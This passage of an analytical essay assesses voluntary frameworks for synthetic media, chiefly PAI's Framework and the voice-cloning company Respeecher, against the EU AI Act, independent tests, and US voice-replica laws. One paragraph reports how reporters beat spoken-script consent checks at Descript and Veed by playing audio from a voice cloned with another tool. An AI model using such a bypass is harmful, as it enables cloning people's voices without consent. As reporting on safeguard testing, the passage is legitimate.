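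Article 50(4) of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, has a lighter rule for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains generated or manipulated content, but in a manner that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". This is close to PAI's answer to Respeecher, but it is legally binding and stricter than practice 11, which accepts indirect disclosure alone. Closing credits may not be enough, because Article 50 requires disclosure by the time people are first exposed to the content. The article does not require consent, so permission to use a voice still depends on contracts and other laws.

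It is debatable whether the rule would have covered *The Brutalist*. Brody is a real person, and most viewers would have assumed that all the Hungarian they heard him speak was his own, which fits the definition. The filmmakers could argue that correcting a few sounds is ordinary editing, but the rule on deepfakes has no exemption for that. The Act's exemption for tools that merely assist with standard editing applies only to the provider's duty to mark the output.

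Respeecher's current policy requires customers who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, but only where the law requires it. The policy separately bans material that is likely to deceive anyone. The company revised the policy a month after Article 50 took effect, and the deepfake clause closely follows the Act's language, so the law probably influenced the clause more than the Framework did.

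## Whether voluntary frameworks work: the criticism and the record since 2023

When the Framework came out, Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies deepfakes, told MIT Technology Review that it was important to raise awareness and start a conversation. But he said that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work", and that watermarks on AI-generated content should be mandatory. The labels that the EU made compulsory in August 2026 are close to what he wanted.

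### The objections at launch

Farid worried about the companies that had not joined. OpenAI could put guardrails on its image generator, but people could still make deepfakes with the open-source one that Stability AI had released. He wanted cloud providers and app stores to ban services that let people make sexual deepfakes without consent. He named Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, which were all PAI partners, so PAI could at least have suggested this to them. The Framework counts app stores among the builders, but its six practices for builders do not include removing apps from a store.

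He also wondered why companies that acknowledged such serious harms weren't asking, "Should we do this in the first place?" One fairly good reason to offer voice cloning is that some people, like James Earl Jones, want a company to recreate their voices. That reason is weaker for a service that will clone anyone's voice.

Two other critics thought PAI had ignored training data. Ilke Demir, who led Intel's work on responsible generative AI, wanted builders to explain what data went into their models and whether the models were biased. She said a model that only generates white people is harmful, but PAI had not listed that harm. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that the guidelines did not mention keeping toxic material out of the data.

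They were right about the text. Practice 6 mentions datasets only as a place to embed disclosure signals. In voice cloning, the main question about training data is whose recordings the company used. Two voice actors have sued the voice-cloning company Lovo, alleging that it used their voices without permission, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. Labeling Lovo's output, however well, would not resolve their complaint.

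Leufer's organisation, Access Now, had already resigned from PAI in October 2020, about a year after joining. When it joined, it had said that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and recognised that PAI's members would never agree on them.

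The letter predates the Framework by more than two years, so it cannot be a judgment of it. Part of the disagreement would also have arisen in almost any organisation that includes the companies it hopes to restrain. But the letter's complaint that membership did not change companies is the right one to test.

### PAI's remedy

The Partnership on AI (PAI) accepted much of the criticism in its 2024 analysis of the first case studies. It responded to the charge that technology companies promote voluntary governance to stave off regulation by writing, "This is often true." But it argued that regulation was not keeping pace and that organisations wanted guidance in the meantime. PAI could not force organisations to follow the practices, but it could require them to report, and civil society could use the reports to hold them to account.

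The remedy depended on organisations joining and continuing to report. Membership grew at first. Meta and Microsoft became supporters in June 2023 and Google followed in July, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*. Meedan, Code for Africa, Thorn, Truepic and a Stanford University institute brought the total to 18 by March 2024, and PAI's website still listed 18 supporters in August 2026. None of the eight newcomers specialises in voice cloning, so Respeecher's direct competitors stayed out.

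Reporting stopped sooner. After the first round of cases in March 2024, five newer supporters contributed cases that November, and Google, Meedan and Code for Africa contributed the last ones in March 2025. Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* announced that the collection was ending "in its current format", after every supporter had published one case.

Respeecher had agreed to contribute a case or analysis every year, which would have meant three by February 2026. The Partnership on AI (PAI) lists only one, from March 2024. PAI's rules let supporters explore a case through a pilot, so Respeecher may have contributed something that PAI did not publish, but outsiders can't use unpublished work to hold the company to account. PAI is more to blame than Respeecher, since it ended the collection and published no second case from anyone.

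The later cases taught the field something, but they analysed other people's conduct and did not make any supporter more accountable. Code for Africa examined a video of a burning South African flag that a political party made with AI and distributed weeks before the 2024 election without disclosing that it was AI-generated. The country's president called the video treasonous. The Stanford researchers found that direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a useful warning in a collection that focuses so heavily on labels.

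The Framework's practices have not changed, despite the planned yearly reviews. In 2024, PAI listed six subjects for future versions, including how to handle the likeness of someone who has died, which matters to Respeecher. A year later, PAI said it would add lessons from the cases "in the coming months".

The Partnership on AI got a written account from every supporter, which is more than many voluntary schemes manage. But holding supporters accountable required a second round of written accounts, in which Respeecher could have reported whether it had finished building the guidelines into the Voice Marketplace and how many requests it had refused.

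Respeecher has acknowledged the weakness of such promises. In *Respeecher's Commitment to Ethical Voice Cloning*, Bulakh (2023) called the company's rules on written consent and trusted clients "guidelines based on an honor system". She presented its work with PAI and four other groups as a way to go further. But PAI does not conduct audits, so this partnership, at least, still relies on an honour system.

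### Voice-cloning companies outside the Framework

Farid's point about outsiders is the best supported. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of voice-cloning tools from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings and easily succeeded with four of the six tools, according to the *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the organisation's director of technology policy.

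ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required Consumer Reports' researchers to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made unauthorized use harder by requiring the customer to speak a particular phrase. Consumer Reports chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards, so the four out of six that required only a declaration are not an estimate for the whole market.

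None of the six companies supports the Framework, and Consumer Reports did not test Respeecher, so the results are not evidence of whether supporters behave well. But they show that two years after the launch, a fraudster whom Respeecher had turned away could easily have gone to another company. Voice cloning had already been misused in 2024, when a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone President Joe Biden's voice for calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

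Proof News looked at eight tools in June 2024 and wrote that Respeecher was the only one that "seems to have a verification process" for permission. Customers who wanted a custom voice had to fill in a form saying whose voice it was and how they planned to use it. Bulakh said the company had chosen to mediate cloning. Consumer Reports later recommended that companies consider this kind of supervision.

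The reporters also got past the automatic checks at Descript and another company, Veed, which required customers to read out a script. They played the script into the microphone in a voice they had cloned with a different tool. Veed called this unrealistic, because anyone who could do it would already have the clone they wanted. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that one lax company can undo the others' precautions.

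This is the most favourable independent evidence about Respeecher, but it is limited. Proof News described the form and quoted the company's rule. It did not report submitting a false request to see whether anyone at Respeecher would catch it.

Little of the difference can be attributed to the Framework. Respeecher had a consent rule before 2023 and sells mainly to studios, and PAI has no consent practice for builders. Descript and Resemble AI introduced their checks without joining the Framework.

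### What companies did with their promises to the White House

The closest thing to a measurement of voluntary promises comes from a different scheme. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

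The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The companies scored highest on watermarks and records of origin, at 92%, although half of them met that commitment automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other half still averaged 84%, better than on any other commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

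Adobe, a launch partner of the Framework, got full marks for watermarks and records of origin but 37% overall.

These scores measure what companies publish, not what they do. A company could score zero because it kept good security practices secret, or score a point for a well-written policy that its staff ignore. The study also doesn't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet on whether binding rules for AI work better. Farid's "rarely" is a sensible judgement that nobody has checked by measurement.

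The study did not score Respeecher, and it assessed the White House commitments rather than the Framework, but Respeecher seems to fit the pattern it found. Companies did best where an industry standard already existed, and most of those that made audio or image models helped to run C2PA. Respeecher's most concrete step was likewise to sign files from the Voice Marketplace with C2PA records. Its consent checks and moderation, which would matter most to a person whose voice was cloned, are much harder to see from outside.

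Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months after signing. PAI tailored its commitments well to each company's role, but phrases such as "best efforts" made them imprecise. Each supporter wrote its own cases, in a single round, and these are a poor substitute for verification.

### Why consent may not be enough

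Even if a company always obtained consent, the owner of a voice could come to harm. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) found this in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, for which they interviewed 20 professional voice actors for about an hour each. Debates about creative work and AI usually focus on consent, credit and compensation. The researchers added privacy, reputation and accountability because much of the harm happened after an actor had handed over a recording.

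One participant was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He had signed a contract covering use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that other companies were renting his voice. Although he had consented, he had not understood what he was agreeing to and could not withdraw.

Other actors' contracts failed in more ordinary ways. An audiobook contract let the publisher replicate the narrator's voice, under a clause in an appendix the narrator never saw. A video game contract banned AI, but the developers never saw that clause and synthesised the actor's voice. Five actors heard their audition recordings in finished work. In another case, someone modified a game and used AI to make an actor's character perform in pornography.

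These are the actors' own accounts, and some of what they described was suspicion or fear. Twenty interviews cannot show how common the problems are, only how consent can fail, but that is enough reason to question a framework that treats consent mainly as something for creators to explain to their audience.

If Respeecher keeps its promise to seek consent for every project, that would deal with the voice assistant's problem. The promise does less for the person behind a ready-made voice on the Voice Marketplace, because that person cannot approve each new line. Sharma and colleagues also found that actors had almost no way to trace their recordings after delivery. Respeecher's signed records could help, but only while they stay attached to the file.

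### Laws on voice replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a right to sue over unauthorised use of their voices, including simulated voices. It also applies to anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. This places a duty on suppliers that the Framework lacks, and it applies whether or not they have joined the Framework. But a general voice-cloning service could argue that unauthorised cloning is not its primary purpose, even if it does little to prevent such cloning.

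The NO FAKES Act, as reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right across the United States. It would let heirs control a replica of someone's voice for up to 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. This would settle who can consent for a dead actor, which PAI left open. The bill would also limit a living adult's licence to ten years and require the contract to describe the intended uses, and a contract like the voice assistant's would have met neither requirement.

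Respeecher reportedly supports the bill. If so, that counts against the suspicion that it joined PAI to prevent regulation. Supporting the bill would also make commercial sense, because the law would make cheaper rivals pay some of the costs of obtaining permission that Respeecher says it already pays.

Both measures rely heavily on lawsuits. An actor has to discover the clone, find out who made it and pay a lawyer, and Sharma and colleagues found that very few of the actors had legal representation or union protection. For actors without either, a company that checks for permission before cloning a voice is more useful than a right to sue afterwards, but it is hard to know which companies check.

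### Outside checks

A voluntary scheme could include outside checks, but PAI's has none. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House also created no way to monitor what companies did about their 2023 commitments. Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined both schemes.

A full audit would probably be excessive for a company like Respeecher. It would be enough for an outsider to choose 20 of the voices the company has cloned, ask for the signed agreements, and submit a few false requests to see whether the company refuses them.
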